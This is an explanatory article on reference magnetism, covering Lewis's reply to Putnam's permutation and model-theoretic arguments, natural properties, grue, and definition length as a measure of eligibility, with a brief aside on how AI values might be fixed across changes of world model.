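# Reference magnetism: natural properties as a constraint on deviant interpretations

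## What fixes what a word refers to

Reference magnetism is the view in the philosophy of language that what a word refers to depends partly on how people use it and partly on the world, because some properties are objectively better candidates for reference than others. The American philosopher David Lewis gave the view its standard form in two papers in the early 1980s, and philosophers still disagree about whether it works.

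Nothing in the sound or spelling of the English word "cat" ties it to cats, and people could have used the same sound for teapots. The word probably applies to cats mostly because of how English speakers use it. They say "cat" when a cat walks in, and they correct a child who says it of a rabbit. But every cat that anyone has ever called a cat also belongs to the class of cats born before the year 2100, and to the class of all cats plus one rock on a planet that nobody will ever visit. Someone who thinks that "cat" applies to cats, and not to the members of one of those odder classes, needs to explain what makes the difference.

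New words often get their referents from old ones. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, imagines a detective who supposes that one person committed certain murders and decides to call that person Jack the Ripper. The name refers to whoever fits the detective's description, or, if nobody fits perfectly, it may refer to whoever comes closest. This explains how the name gets its referent only if words like "murder" already have theirs, so Lewis asks, "But where did the old language get its reference?" A dictionary doesn't help, since it explains words by other words.

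### Interpretation, use and fit

An *interpretation* of a language assigns a thing to each name and a class or property to each predicate. A predicate is a word, such as "cat" or "purrs", that is true of some things and false of others. One interpretation of "Felix purrs" assigns a certain animal to "Felix" and the things that purr to "purrs". Another assigns the Eiffel Tower to "Felix" and the things made of iron to "purrs". The sentence is true under both interpretations, so its truth alone does little to determine what its words refer to.

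*Use* covers what speakers do with their language, such as saying "the milk is off" after sniffing the carton. An interpretation has good *fit* to the extent that it agrees with this use. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (Williams 2011) gives a French example. Suppose French speakers have a convention of saying "la neige est blanche" only when they believe that snow is white. Then a fitting interpretation of French must make that sentence true in exactly the situations where snow is white. People assert, ask and command with whole sentences, so the evidence about a single word like "neige" comes only through the sentences that contain it.

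On the simplest account, the data are a community's *total theory*, which consists of all the sentences it accepts. For present-day English speakers, it includes the sentences that cats have kittens, that bread goes stale and that Paris is in France, along with a great deal of science. An interpretation fits the data by making these sentences true, or as many of them as possible. Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, admits that this account has room for "the language of the encyclopedia" but not for ordinary conversation, where people talk with intentions towards one another and expectations about one another. He was willing to argue from it anyway because he thought the same problem would arise on a richer account.

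However, an interpretation can easily fit the evidence of how people use words. Hilary Putnam, another American philosopher, argued from 1977 onwards that one can reassign the referents of all the words together so that every accepted sentence stays true. Saul Kripke raised a related doubt about what rule a person follows in doing arithmetic. An interpretation that fits all the evidence of use but is plainly not what the speakers mean is called a *deviant interpretation*. If Putnam and Kripke are right, there are a great many of these, and more evidence of the same sort won't rule them out.

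### Abundant properties and the natural minority

There are plenty of properties that a deviant interpretation could assign to a word. For Lewis, any class of things is a property, however miscellaneous, and its members need not be actual. The property of being a donkey is the class of all donkeys, including the merely possible ones. Few philosophers have followed Lewis in identifying properties with classes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* notes. But one can reject that view and still accept that for nearly every way of dividing things into two groups, however arbitrary, there is a property that everything in one group has and everything in the other lacks.

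Suppose there are only ten things: two cats, a spoon, the Moon and six others. They form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 classes, counting the empty class and the class of all ten. Any two of the things are together in exactly 256 of those classes. If every class is a property, then, the two cats share no more properties than a cat and a spoon do. Lewis guesses that there are at least beth-2 things, actual and possible. Beth-2 is the infinite size reached by starting with the set of whole numbers and twice taking the set of all subsets. There would then be at least beth-3 properties, and English has expressions for only a vanishingly small fraction of them.

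So abundant properties are useless for saying which things resemble each other. They are equally useless for saying which things change, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* points out. If every class counts as a property, and a thing changes whenever it gains or loses one, then everything is always changing. When we ordinarily talk about resemblance and change, we seem to assume far fewer properties.

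Lewis calls the properties on the shorter list *natural*, using the word as the opposite of "arbitrary" or "gerrymandered", not of "man-made". A natural property is one whose instances are objectively alike. Naturalness comes in degrees. Being a triangle is more natural than being a figure with three to five sides, none more than one and a half times as long as another. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, give the example of negative charge, which Lewis would rank far above the property of either being negatively charged or belonging to a spoon. At the top of the scale are the *perfectly natural* properties, which Lewis expected physics to discover. Mass and charge are likely cases. The idea is old. Plato wrote of dividing things at their natural joints, and Indian philosophers of the Nyāya-Vaiśeṣika school distinguished genuine universals from merely nominal properties.

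The best-known unnatural property comes from the American philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented it for a puzzle about induction. Choose a time *t*, say the first moment of the year 2100. A thing is *grue* if people examine it before *t* and it is green, or if they do not examine it before *t* and it is blue. A green emerald now in a museum is grue because people have already examined it. A blue sapphire that miners first dig up in 2150 will also be grue, because nobody will have examined it before *t*, but a green emerald first dug up that year will not be. Grue things do not have to change colour, and *Goodman's original definition of grue* quotes Goodman to correct the common misreading that they do.

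Goodman's worry was that every green emerald examined so far supports "all emeralds are grue" just as it supports "all emeralds are green", although the two predict different colours for emeralds first examined after *t*. Grue also raises a problem for reference. Everything people have examined and called green is also grue, and everything they have examined and refused to call green is not grue, so past labelling doesn't settle whether "green" means green or grue. The general sentences speakers accept, such as that leaves will look much the same in 2150 as they do now, don't settle it either, because a deviant interpretation can reassign the other words in those sentences to match.

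Lewis uses *eligibility* to mean how good a candidate something is to be a referent because of its own naturalness. In *Putnam's Paradox* he ranks the silver things as more eligible than the metal things, the metal things above the green things, and the green things above the grue things. The silver things come first because they share a chemical element, whereas metals are a family of such elements. A leaf, an emerald and a painted door are all green for different physical reasons, and defining grue takes two colours and a date of inspection. The grue things are still much more eligible than the countless classes whose members are grouped by no principle at all.

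Individual things also differ in eligibility, which affects what "cat" refers to. Lewis compares a cat named Bruce with a cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter, presumably mostly air, that is always a few steps behind him. Density and chemical makeup change abruptly at Bruce's edge, but little changes at the chunk's edge, so Bruce is a highly eligible referent and the chunk is a poor one.

Lewis describes three accounts of what makes a property natural and does not choose among them. The first uses David Armstrong's *universals*, repeatable entities that are wholly present in each thing that has them. Armstrong held that universals are sparse, so there is no universal of being grue or of being owned by Fred. If he is right, a perfectly natural property is the class of exactly those things that share a single universal. The second account does without universals and defines the natural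 classes by resemblance, which it takes as a basic fact. The relation has to be an awkward one, in which some things resemble one another and do not likewise resemble any of certain other things. The third takes naturalness itself as basic and offers no analysis. Which account is true may not matter much for a theory of reference, so long as the difference between natural and unnatural properties is objective and comes in degrees. Some philosophers deny that it is objective and think that talk of natural properties projects human interests onto the world.

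### Merrill's suggestion

More exactly, reference magnetism is the view that the correct interpretation of a language is the one that best balances fit and eligibility. When two interpretations fit equally well, the one with the more natural referents is correct.

The idea began with the philosopher G. H. Merrill's 1980 response to Putnam's argument against realists, who think that even a theory that passes every test could be false. Merrill suggested that realists reply that the world has an objective structure of properties and relations, and that only interpretations that respect this structure count. He was not a realist and did not believe this himself. Lewis, a realist, wrote in 1983 that he would "gratefully accept the offer", and he defended the proposal again the following year.

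He first stated it in an all-or-nothing form. A class is eligible to be what a predicate applies to if its members are exactly the things under discussion that share some natural property. An eligible interpretation assigns only eligible classes, and the intended interpretation is an eligible one that makes the theory true. If natural properties are rare, there may be few such interpretations, or none. A realist can welcome this result because it means a theory can fail.

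But Lewis could find no good place for a sharp line between eligible and ineligible referents. Admitting only perfectly natural properties would exclude cats, while admitting everything with a finite definition in perfectly natural terms would include far too much. So he made eligibility a matter of degree, with cats and pencils some way down the scale, connected to the properties of physics by long chains of definition. He also let eligibility trade off against fit, since people do manage to refer to unnatural things. "Grue" means grue because Goodman's explicit definition outweighs the referent's low eligibility. Lewis conceded that the terms of the trade-off are vague and that some indeterminacy would remain.

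The magnet metaphor came a little later, when philosophers borrowed it from a 1984 paper by Harold Hodes. Some evidence for the pattern it describes does not depend on Lewis's theory. Williams discusses a case from Hartry Field, who argued that the use of "mass" before the twentieth century fitted two quantities equally well: rest mass and relativistic mass, which also counts energy of motion. Physicists now mostly use the word for rest mass, which does not vary with the observer's frame of reference. If it is right to say today that Newton talked about mass, then his word seems to have referred to rest mass, the more interesting quantity, although nothing in his use favoured it. The case is not decisive, because Field concluded that the old word was indeterminate between the two, and Lewis himself cites it as an example of indeterminacy. Williams adds that a causal theory of reference could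 also explain why Newton's word referred to rest mass, without appealing to naturalness, if rest mass is what did the causing.

Philosophers also disagree about how far Lewis endorsed the simple theory. Schwarz, in *Lewis on magnetism*, denies that it was Lewis's own account of meaning. On this reading, Lewis offered the theory to people who share some of Putnam's assumptions, and his own theory used naturalness mainly to settle what people believe and desire. Sud, in *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate*, finds Schwarz's case persuasive. Lewis does write that it would be better to begin with thought and go on to language, but he also thought that this would only move the problem. On either reading, the question remains whether naturalness can select the right interpretation.

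Someone who doubts reference magnetism can still accept a more cautious thesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dorr and Hawthorne suggest that natural properties are easier to refer to, in the sense that thinkers refer to them in a larger share of the physically possible worlds. If there are intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe, they are much more likely to have a word for triangles than a word for figures with three to five sides. That seems right, but it is a claim about what usually happens. It does not show that the more natural candidate is the correct one in a given case, as an answer to Putnam must.

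A similar choice arises for AI systems. A developer who wants a system to value human welfare can give it only a limited number of examples, which will also fit other values. If the system later replaces its *world model*, its internal account of what exists and how it behaves, something must also determine what the old value refers to in the new model. A preference for natural candidates might select the right one, or one that is simple but wrong. Does such a preference select the correct interpretation of a word or thought, and could it do the same for an AI system's values?

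## Putnam's argument and Lewis's reply to it

The easiest way to build a deviant interpretation is to scramble the ordinary one. Suppose the world contains only Felix the cat, Rex the dog, and the Moon. The language has two names, "Felix" and "Rex", and one predicate, "purrs". It also has logical words, such as "not", "and", "something" and "is the same thing as". On the ordinary interpretation, "Felix" refers to Felix, "Rex" refers to Rex, and "purrs" applies only to Felix.

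A new interpretation has the Moon wherever the ordinary one has Felix, and vice versa. Rex stays where he is.

| | Ordinary interpretation | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| "Felix" refers to | Felix | the Moon |
| "Rex" refers to | Rex | Rex |
| "purrs" applies to | Felix only | the Moon only |

"Felix purrs" is still true, because "Felix" now refers to the Moon and "purrs" now applies to the Moon. "Rex purrs" is still false. "Exactly two things do not purr" is true on both interpretations, although the two are Rex and the Moon on the first and Rex and Felix on the second. Someone who knew only which sentences were true could not tell the two interpretations apart. There are six ways to rearrange three things, counting the one that moves nothing, so even this tiny language has six interpretations that agree on every sentence.

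Williams (2005), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, gives the general proof. Let φ be a *permutation* of the domain, which means a function that takes each thing under discussion to some thing under discussion and reaches each of them exactly once. In the example, φ(Felix) is the Moon. Write φ⁻¹ for the function that undoes φ. If a name N ordinarily refers to *a*, let it now refer to φ(*a*). If a predicate P ordinarily applies to the members of a class E, let it now apply to a thing *x* exactly when φ⁻¹(*x*) is in E. Then each of these lines is true if and only if the next one is:

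- "N is P" is true on the new interpretation.
- φ⁻¹(φ(*a*)) is in E.
- *a* is in E.
- "N is P" is true on the ordinary interpretation.

The same reasoning works for words like "loves", which relate two things. Sentences built with "not" or "and" also keep their truth values, because these depend only on the truth of their parts. "Something is P" keeps its truth value because φ reaches the whole domain. If something is in E, then φ takes it to a thing to which P now applies, and conversely. Statements of identity keep their truth values because φ never takes two things to one.

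The two interpretations would still match if Felix stopped purring, because the new one can assign "purrs" the property of being the φ-image of something that purrs, rather than a fixed list of things. If Felix falls silent, the Moon loses that property, and "Felix purrs" becomes false on both interpretations. A permuted interpretation can therefore match the ordinary one in every possible situation, and Williams notes that the argument extends to languages with words like "possibly". Pointing at Felix while saying his name doesn't rule out the new interpretation either. As Putnam (1980) remarks in *Models and Reality*, what a gesture refers to is at least as puzzling as what a word refers to.

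### Making any consistent theory true

A permutation changes what words refer to but not which sentences are true, so a sentence that is false on the ordinary interpretation is also false on every permuted one. To argue against realists, Putnam needed a stronger method, one that could find an interpretation that makes a theory true even if it is false on the ordinary one.

The logician Leon Henkin had published such a method in 1949. It starts with any consistent theory, meaning one from which nobody can derive a contradiction. It then produces a *model* of the theory, an interpretation on which all its sentences are true. Williams illustrates the method with a theory of two sentences, "Something is a dog" and "Something is not a dog".

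The theory has no names, so we first add "Fido" to name an example for the first sentence and "Betsy" to name an example for the second. This adds "Fido is a dog" and "Betsy is not a dog" to the theory.

The second step is to fill out the theory until it contains, for every sentence of the language, either that sentence or its negation. "Fido is not Betsy" must be included, since one is a dog and the other isn't. Other sentences could go either way, such as "Everything is either Fido or Betsy". We include it to keep the example small, since its negation would require a third name for something that is neither Fido nor Betsy. A richer theory may require alternating between adding names and filling out the theory infinitely many times.

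The third step makes a domain out of the names. Two names go into the same group if the theory contains the sentence that equates them. Here there are two groups, one containing only the word "Fido" and the other only "Betsy". Each name refers to the group that contains it. "Dog" applies to a group if the theory contains the sentence "N is a dog" for some name N in the group, so it applies to the first group and not to the second. Both original sentences are now true, although the domain contains no animals.

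The groups of words in the domain can be replaced with any other objects, as long as there are the right number of them. If we replace the first group with the number 0 and the second with 1, "dog" applies to 0. Two fish or two atoms would also work, because the sentences in the theory settle which members of the domain "dog" applies to, and what those members are like makes no difference.

The two methods can give different results in a world without dogs. Suppose the domain contains only a fish and a stone. "Something is a dog" is false on the ordinary interpretation. Swapping the fish and the stone doesn't change this, because "dog" still applies to nothing. Henkin's method lets "dog" apply to the stone, which makes the sentence true.

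In *Realism and Reason*, Putnam (1977) used this second kind of construction to argue against realism. He imagined a theory that is ideal by human standards: consistent, complete, simple, beautiful and, as far as anyone can tell, right about every observation. He assumed that the world has infinitely many pieces and that the theory implies there are infinitely many things. The theory then has a model with exactly as many members as the world has pieces. If we pair each member with a piece and let the theory's words refer to the corresponding pieces, the theory is true of the world.

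A realist will object that this is not the intended interpretation. Putnam asks in reply what "intended" could mean here. When there seems to be a cow in front of the speaker, the theory contains the sentence "There is a cow in front of me", and the new interpretation makes that sentence true, along with the rest of the theory. So it meets every constraint that observation or theory imposes. Putnam concludes that it makes no sense to suppose that an ideal theory is false.

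His 1980 paper makes a similar point using set theory. The usual axioms imply that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. But Thoralf Skolem pointed out in 1922 that these axioms, if they have a model at all, have one with no more members than there are whole numbers. The two claims are consistent because a set counts as "uncountable" in the small model when the model contains no pairing of its members with the whole numbers, even if such a pairing exists outside the model. Putnam extended the result to the whole of science. Even if we fixed the actual values of every magnitude that anyone could ever measure, some unintended models would still agree with all of them.

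Lewis called the mathematics that the argument needs "pretty trivial". If a consistent theory is defined as one that has a model, we can replace the members of any such model with things in the world, and move the referents of the words along with them, whenever the world has enough things in it. So any world can satisfy any theory, unless the world is too small or the theory is inconsistent. Harder theorems let us define consistency by what people can derive, as Henkin's method does, and show that any infinite world is large enough. The exceptions shouldn't comfort realists much, because it would be incredible enough if a consistent theory could be wrong only about how many things there are. Lewis also noticed that the proof never uses the assumption that the theory is ideal, so if it works, it works for any consistent theory, even a bad one.

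The British mathematician Max Newman had made much the same point half a century earlier. Bertrand Russell had argued in 1927 that people know only the *structure* of the parts of the world they don't perceive. They know that these parts stand in some relation with a certain pattern, but not what the relation is. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that any collection of things has every structure that its number of members allows. If the pattern requires a relation between *a* and each of *b*, *c* and *d*, and between no other pairs, such a relation always exists, because one can specify it by listing the pairs. Russell's view therefore implies that people know almost nothing about the unperceived world except how many things are in it. Newman also considered the reply that only "real" relations should count, which is close to what Merrill suggested to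 realists in 1980.

### "Just more theory"

Lewis blames the trouble on an assumption about how words get their referents. Suppose his detective decides that two people committed the murders, and calls them Jack the Ripper and Jill the Slasher. The two names get their referents together, from whichever pair of people makes the detective's story true. What Lewis calls *global descriptivism* extends this account to every word in the language at once, so that the correct interpretation is whichever one makes the community's total theory true. But in nearly any world, countless interpretations do this. He concludes that global descriptivism is at best part of the account and that something else must constrain reference.

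Many philosophers would say that the missing constraint is causal. "Felix" refers to the cat because the cat, not the Moon, causes people to use the name. Putnam's reply to this and every similar proposal is that adding a causal theory of reference "is just adding more theory".

Adding people's utterances to the three-thing world shows what he means. Suppose the speakers accept the sentence "'Felix' refers to whatever causes people to say 'Felix'." The swap changes "causes" and "refers" as it changed "purrs". "Causes" now stands for a relation that the Moon has to an utterance whenever Felix causes that utterance, and "refers" stands for a relation that the name has to the Moon. Both the new sentence and "'Felix' refers to Felix" are true on the swapped interpretation. The causal theory would help only if "causes" were already attached to the right relation, and Putnam thinks this would take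 "metaphysical glue".

Lewis replies that this gets the constraint wrong. A causal constraint requires the referent of "Felix" to be something that actually causes people to say "Felix". It doesn't require the correct interpretation to make certain sentences about causation true. The Moon doesn't cause people to say "Felix", and reinterpreting the word "causes" won't change that. Likewise, if naturalness is the constraint, the referents must be natural. An interpretation that assigns odd classes to "cat" and "purrs" can't meet this constraint by making the word "natural" apply to those classes.

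This can still look like a trick, because a sceptic can always repeat the challenge. If someone explains how determinate reference is possible by describing a constraint, the sceptic says that the answer means nothing definite until its own words have determinate reference, and asks how they got it. Repeating the answer begs the question, and a different answer invites the same challenge. Lewis, following the philosopher Michael Devitt, thinks this shows something about the rules of debate, not about reference. The answer may still be correct, and its words may have determinate reference because of the very constraint it describes.

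A better reason for sharing Putnam's suspicion is that people made their languages, so it seems that they must also have made reference work as it does. As Putnam puts it, "We interpret our languages or nothing does". If a constraint holds only because people have adopted it, then their adopting it is one more thing they say or think, and a deviant interpretation can accommodate it like the rest. Lewis accepts this reasoning but rejects its starting point. On his view, what people say and think settles neither what they refer to nor what determines reference.

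Putnam also seems to need the distinction that he refuses to allow Lewis. He grants that people could refer determinately if they had some non-natural power to grasp things directly, and he objects only that there is no scientific reason to believe in such powers. But if "Felix causes our use of his name" is just more theory, then so is "We grasp Felix directly". If real grasping could fix reference without help from anyone's theory of grasping, then real causation could do so too. Lewis finds nothing in what Putnam says to explain why supernatural contact with a cat would fix reference when ordinary contact would not, and it is hard to see what the explanation would be.

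None of this proves that such a constraint exists. Lewis infers that one must exist from the fact that Putnam's conclusion is unbelievable, much as one would reject a proof that there are no people before finding the mistake in it. Putnam drops a different assumption. On his view, to understand a language is to know how to verify its sentences, and it is a mistake to describe the complete use of a language and then ask which interpretation goes with it. It is then trivial that "cat" refers to cats, and an interpretation on which it refers to dogs is wrong because nobody means that by it. But his view also implies that nobody can make sense of the idea that an ideal theory is false. Realists won't accept that, but someone without their confidence can reasonably say that Lewis has shown only that a constraint *could* answer Putnam.

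### Naturalness or causes

A philosopher who favours a causal constraint can also use Lewis's reply, so Lewis needs some other reason to prefer naturalness. Lewis thinks that causal connections matter to reference, but as part of what speakers believe. A person who can't tell a beech from an elm may still think of beeches as the trees that gave rise to people's use of the word "beech". The causal connection then helps to fix the referent because it is part of the description. Lewis calls this *causal descriptivism*. It gives the same results as a causal theory where the causal theory is right, and it copes better with cases in which causes and descriptions favour different referents. But the descriptions are part of the speakers' theory, and deviant interpretations can always make that theory true. Since Lewis treats causation as part of the theory, he needs something else to constrain reference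 from outside it.

He also doubts that anyone has a causal theory that covers a whole language. Philosophers have a fairly good one for the names of people and places and a sketchy one for the names of chemicals and species, but he thinks they have no idea how the theory would go for a word like "in".

Naturalness is a feature of the referents themselves. The ordinary interpretation assigns to "purrs" the class of things that purr, and the permuted one assigns the class of things whose φ-images or originals purr. The second class takes longer to define, because the definition must also specify the swap. The permuted interpretation will therefore usually be less natural, but Williams points out that nothing guarantees this. Every truth about the complex numbers stays true if one swaps each number with its complex conjugate, which exchanges *i* and −*i*, and neither of these seems more natural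 than the other. If the universe repeated itself endlessly, one could likewise swap each thing with its twin in the next repetition. These cases probably shouldn't worry Lewis much, since it isn't obvious that "*i*" has a determinate referent, and there is little reason to think that the universe repeats itself.

Some indeterminacy may remain among less strange candidates. W. V. Quine asked what makes a word refer to rabbits and not to attached parts of rabbits, or to brief stages in the lives of rabbits. Lewis thinks these are at most slightly less eligible than rabbits. Henkin's interpretations raise a different difficulty. They are not built by adding a swap to the ordinary interpretation, so there is no general reason to expect them to be more complicated. Whether cats are better candidates than numbers therefore depends on the lengths of their definitions.

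At a conference in 1982, Putnam called Lewis's talk of elite classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". He had earlier compared the view that the world sorts things into kinds with the view that the world gives things their names. He also said that the idea of elite classes conflicted with physicalism, roughly the view that physics describes everything there is at the most basic level. Lewis answers that there is nothing wrong with sounding medieval if the medievals were right, and that the belief that all classifications are equal is peculiar to the twentieth century. He also replies that physicalists take physics at face value, and that physicists claim to discover which properties are special. Someone who thinks that no properties are special has to explain what that part of physics is about.

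This is a good defence of natural properties, but it doesn't answer the other half of the complaint, which is that charge may be objectively more natural than being grue without this making any difference to what words refer to. Williams offers an answer on Lewis's behalf, starting from Lewis's account of laws of nature. Suppose that one physical theory is exactly like another except for an extra law about what atoms would do if they travelled faster than light. No atom ever does, so the two theories fit all the particular facts equally well. Lewis would say that the extra law is not really a law, because the laws are whatever the best theory contains, and the theory without it is simpler. Likewise, if the correct interpretation of a language is the best theory of how people use it, then it has to be simple as well as fit that use. Lewis thought that we can compare the simplicity of theories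 fairly only if we state them in natural terms. On this account, natural properties matter because they are part of what makes one theory better than another, not because they exert any pull on words. The answer won't satisfy someone who doubts that the best theory of a language is correct *because* it is the best, but it does make the constraint look less like something invented to defeat Putnam.

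### How much can naturalness overrule?

A more worrying objection uses Lewis's argument about causes. David Chalmers, in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, points out that naturalness, like causation, seems to matter more for some words than for others. "Mass" has to refer to something natural. The requirement is weaker for "weight", which would otherwise presumably refer to mass, and weaker still for "Canberra". These differences match speakers' attitudes. When people learn that some of the yellow stuff they have been collecting is an element and some is fool's gold, they judge that "gold" refers only to the element. So perhaps naturalness matters only where speakers take themselves to be talking about a natural kind. Chalmers calls this view *weak* reference magnetism. On Lewis's *strong* version, naturalness helps to fix reference whether or not speakers have any such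 belief.

Chalmers asks whether naturalness can overrule the judgements speakers would make if they knew all the relevant facts and thought carefully. If it can, then "Europe" might refer to a rectangular region, because a rectangle is more natural than the convoluted area everyone has in mind. Most of what people believe about Europe's borders would then be false. That is very hard to accept, especially as the linguistic evidence for reference magnetism comes mainly from speakers' judgements about cases like gold. But if naturalness can't overrule those judgements, it seems to add little to what speakers' beliefs already determine. Naturalness might only need to fix the referent of a single word, "natural", and beliefs such as "gold is a natural kind" could then fix the referents of other words. Chalmers considers this possible but odd.

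However, weak reference magnetism can't answer Putnam by itself. "Gold is a natural kind" is another sentence that speakers accept, and a deviant interpretation can make it true by reassigning "natural". Chalmers agrees that something outside speakers' theories must help to fix reference. He suggests that conscious acquaintance fixes the referents of some basic concepts, such as colour concepts, and that the inferences people make with a word like "and" fix its meaning. Naturalness might still play a smaller role where speakers reason badly or where their dispositions don't settle what a word refers to.

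If naturalness only broke ties, it could still rule out permuted interpretations, because they fit the accepted sentences exactly as well as the ordinary one does. But it could not account for error. Suppose that a community accepts "Something is a dog" in a world that has no dogs. The ordinary interpretation makes the sentence false, and one on which "dog" applies to a stone makes it true. A real community would also accept thousands of sentences about barking, puppies and bones, and an interpretation that made them all true would have to assign much stranger classes. It would still fit the accepted sentences better than the ordinary interpretation does, so for these people to be wrong about dogs, naturalness has to outweigh fit.

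Chalmers could reply that the data should include what people *would* say if they knew the facts. They would then withdraw the sentence, and the ordinary interpretation would no longer be at a disadvantage. This makes the data much richer than the total theory that Lewis and Putnam argue about. The reply also requires an account of knowing the facts that doesn't already assume that people's thoughts have the right referents. Lewis doesn't need these extra data, because he lets naturalness outweigh some of what people accept. But then he needs the balance to favour naturalness in the case of the dogs and fit in the case of Europe, and his vague trade-off doesn't guarantee either.

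## Measuring naturalness by length of definition

Lewis expects physics to discover the perfectly natural properties, but people had words for cats, sticks and stars long before anyone had a word for the colour of a quark. This seems to count against a theory on which natural properties make the best referents. Lewis answers that the correct interpretation of a language is the one that does best on balance, and an interpretation on which "cat" refers to a quark colour would fit very badly with what people say about cats. He still needs the class of cats to be a better candidate than most other classes, and it is, because the "chains of definability" from the perfectly natural properties to cats are long but far shorter than those to the utterly miscellaneous classes.

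The chains of definitions are easiest to follow in chemistry. Theodore Sider's *Naturalness, Intrinsicality, and Duplication* (1993) lists four properties in order of decreasing naturalness: having unit positive charge, being a proton, being a hydrogen atom and being a water molecule. A hydrogen atom consists of a proton and an electron bonded together. To get the full definition, we replace "proton" with its definition in terms of quarks, and keep replacing terms until only perfectly natural ones are left. Being a water molecule is less natural than being a hydrogen atom because its definition has to include the definitions of both hydrogen and oxygen atoms.

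### From single properties to whole interpretations

*Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference* (Williams 2010) makes the measure more exact. It starts from a *canonical language*, which contains predicates for perfectly natural properties, some logical vocabulary such as "not", "and", "everything" and "is the same thing as", and no other predicates. A formula of this language defines a property if, necessarily, it is true of all and only the things that have the property. The *definition length* of a property is the length of the shortest formula that defines it. A simple way to measure length is to count connectives (words like "and" and "not"). If positive charge and a mass of one kilogram are both perfectly natural, each has length 0 and the property of having both has length 1. If we count every symbol instead, each has length 1 and the property of having both has length 3.

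An interpretation assigns properties to many words at once, so we also need a way to combine the lengths. Williams adds them up. This is possible only because lengths are numbers. Suppose that a language has three predicates, and that we can say which of two properties is more natural but not by how much. Three interpretations, A, B and C, might then compare like this:

| | Most natural referent | Next | Least natural referent |
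|---|---|---|---|
| "rock" | A | B | C |
| "tree" | B | C | A |
| "human" | C | A | B |

A does better than B on two of the three words, B does better than C on two, and C does better than A on two, so no interpretation is best, just as an election can have no candidate who beats all the others. Adding up the lengths of the definitions gives a ranking. Suppose the definitions of the three words have 10, 90 and 20 symbols under A, 20, 10 and 60 under B, and 30, 20 and 10 under C. The totals are 120, 90 and 60, so C is the most eligible.

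Adding the lengths also connects eligibility to the simplicity of theories, on which Williams bases his defence of Lewis. A theory of what English words refer to might include the axiom "'is an atom' applies to something if and only if it is an atom". To measure how simple the theory is, Williams replaces the final "atom" with its definition in perfectly natural terms, and does the same in every other axiom. The theory's length is then the length of the original axioms plus the definition lengths of all the referents.

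### Why the vocabulary has to be fixed

Lewis had found that his account of laws of nature needs a fixed vocabulary. On that account, the laws come from the true system that best combines simplicity with information. Without a fixed vocabulary, we could take any system S, however long, and invent a predicate "P" that applies to everything in any possible world where S holds and to nothing in any other world. The single axiom "Something is P" can then be true only if S is. Lewis points out that if such axioms were allowed, the simplest system could also contain every truth. Every regularity would then be a law, even that all the cups in a certain kitchen are chipped.

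One objection to "Something is P" is that nobody can derive anything about cups from it. Lewis considers requiring that people be able to deduce a system's consequences by stated rules, but he doubts that this would be enough by itself. So he requires that the basic words in the axioms refer only to perfectly natural properties. "P" must then be replaced by its definition, which will presumably be about as long as S was. Lewis admits that saying what makes one formulation simpler than another is still an "unsolved and difficult problem".

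The same trick would ruin the measure of eligibility, because anyone could introduce a one-letter name for the class of all cats plus one distant rock, and that class would then have as short a definition as any. Requiring definitions to use perfectly natural vocabulary prevents this, but it may seem odd to judge a theory about language by its length in the language of physics. Williams asks whether general relativity is simpler than the equations of population ecology just because statements about foxes take so long to define in terms of particles. He replies that scientists rarely choose between a theory of gravity and a theory of foxes. Rival theories about foxes all have similarly long definitions, so the extra length roughly cancels out. This reply works less well for interpretations, because a deviant interpretation may assign to words things of a completely different kind from those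 the speakers have in mind.

### Setting length against fit

Neither Lewis nor Williams writes the trade-off as an equation, but a simple version would be:

score(I) = misfit(I) + λ × (sum of the definition lengths of the referents that I assigns)

Here I is an interpretation, and misfit(I) is the number of accepted sentences that are false on it. The positive weight λ sets how many false sentences one extra symbol counts as. The correct interpretation is the one with the lowest score.

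Suppose that speakers call three lumps of fool's gold "gold", that the element has a definition of 40 symbols, and that the property of being either the element or fool's gold has a definition of 70. If "gold" refers to the element, three accepted sentences are false and the score is 3 + 40λ. If it refers to both substances, all three are true and the score is 70λ. The scores are equal when the weight λ is 0.1. If λ is larger, "gold" refers to the element alone and the speakers were wrong about the three lumps. If λ is smaller, it refers to both substances and they were right. If 0.1 is within the range that Lewis leaves vague, it is indeterminate what "gold" refers to.

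It also matters how we measure misfit. A definition adds to the score once, but each mistaken sentence adds to it separately. If the speakers had called 300 lumps of fool's gold "gold", λ would have to be greater than 10 for the word to refer to the element. It seems wrong that people could change what they are talking about merely by making the same mistake more often. We could instead use the proportion of accepted sentences that are false, but then a single false sentence in a large total theory would barely affect the score. Lewis also leaves open how to measure misfit.

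The size of the weight doesn't matter for permuted interpretations, as long as it isn't zero. They make the same sentences true as the ordinary interpretation, so only the lengths can differ. The obvious way to define the scrambled property is to add something about the swap to the shortest definition of purring. Williams notes that if the shortest definition has *n* symbols, the new one has at least *n* + 1. If every predicate needs such an addition, the scrambled interpretation of a language with a thousand predicates will be at least a thousand symbols longer.

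However, definition length depends on the shortest description there is, and *n* + 1 is only the length of the shortest one known. Imagine a world in which every positively charged particle has a negatively charged partner, and let the permutation swap the partners. "The things that the swap takes positive things to" is a fairly long description, but it picks out exactly the negatively charged particles, which one symbol can define if negative charge is perfectly natural. A deviant interpretation would need a coincidence like this for nearly all of its predicates, which is hard to believe. Still, the argument shows only that Putnam's side hasn't produced an equally short deviant interpretation, not that none exists.

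### Green and grue from two vocabularies

The measure should at least rank green as more natural than grue. Let G mean "is green", B "is blue" and E "is examined before 2100". Green is then simply G, which is one symbol. Grue is (E and G) or (not-E and B), which has eight symbols, not counting brackets: four letters and four connectives. No definition of grue using only these letters with "and", "or" and "not" is shorter.

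Goodman also invented a companion for grue, called *bleen*. A thing is bleen if people examine it before 2100 and it is blue, or if they do not and it is green. Suppose now that the undefined words are "grue", "bleen" and E. Something is green if people examine it before 2100 and it is grue, or if they do not and it is bleen. That definition has exactly the same form as the previous one, so the ranking reverses:

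| | Length from "green" and "blue" | Length from "grue" and "bleen" |
|---|---|---|
| green | 1 | 8 |
| grue | 8 | 1 |

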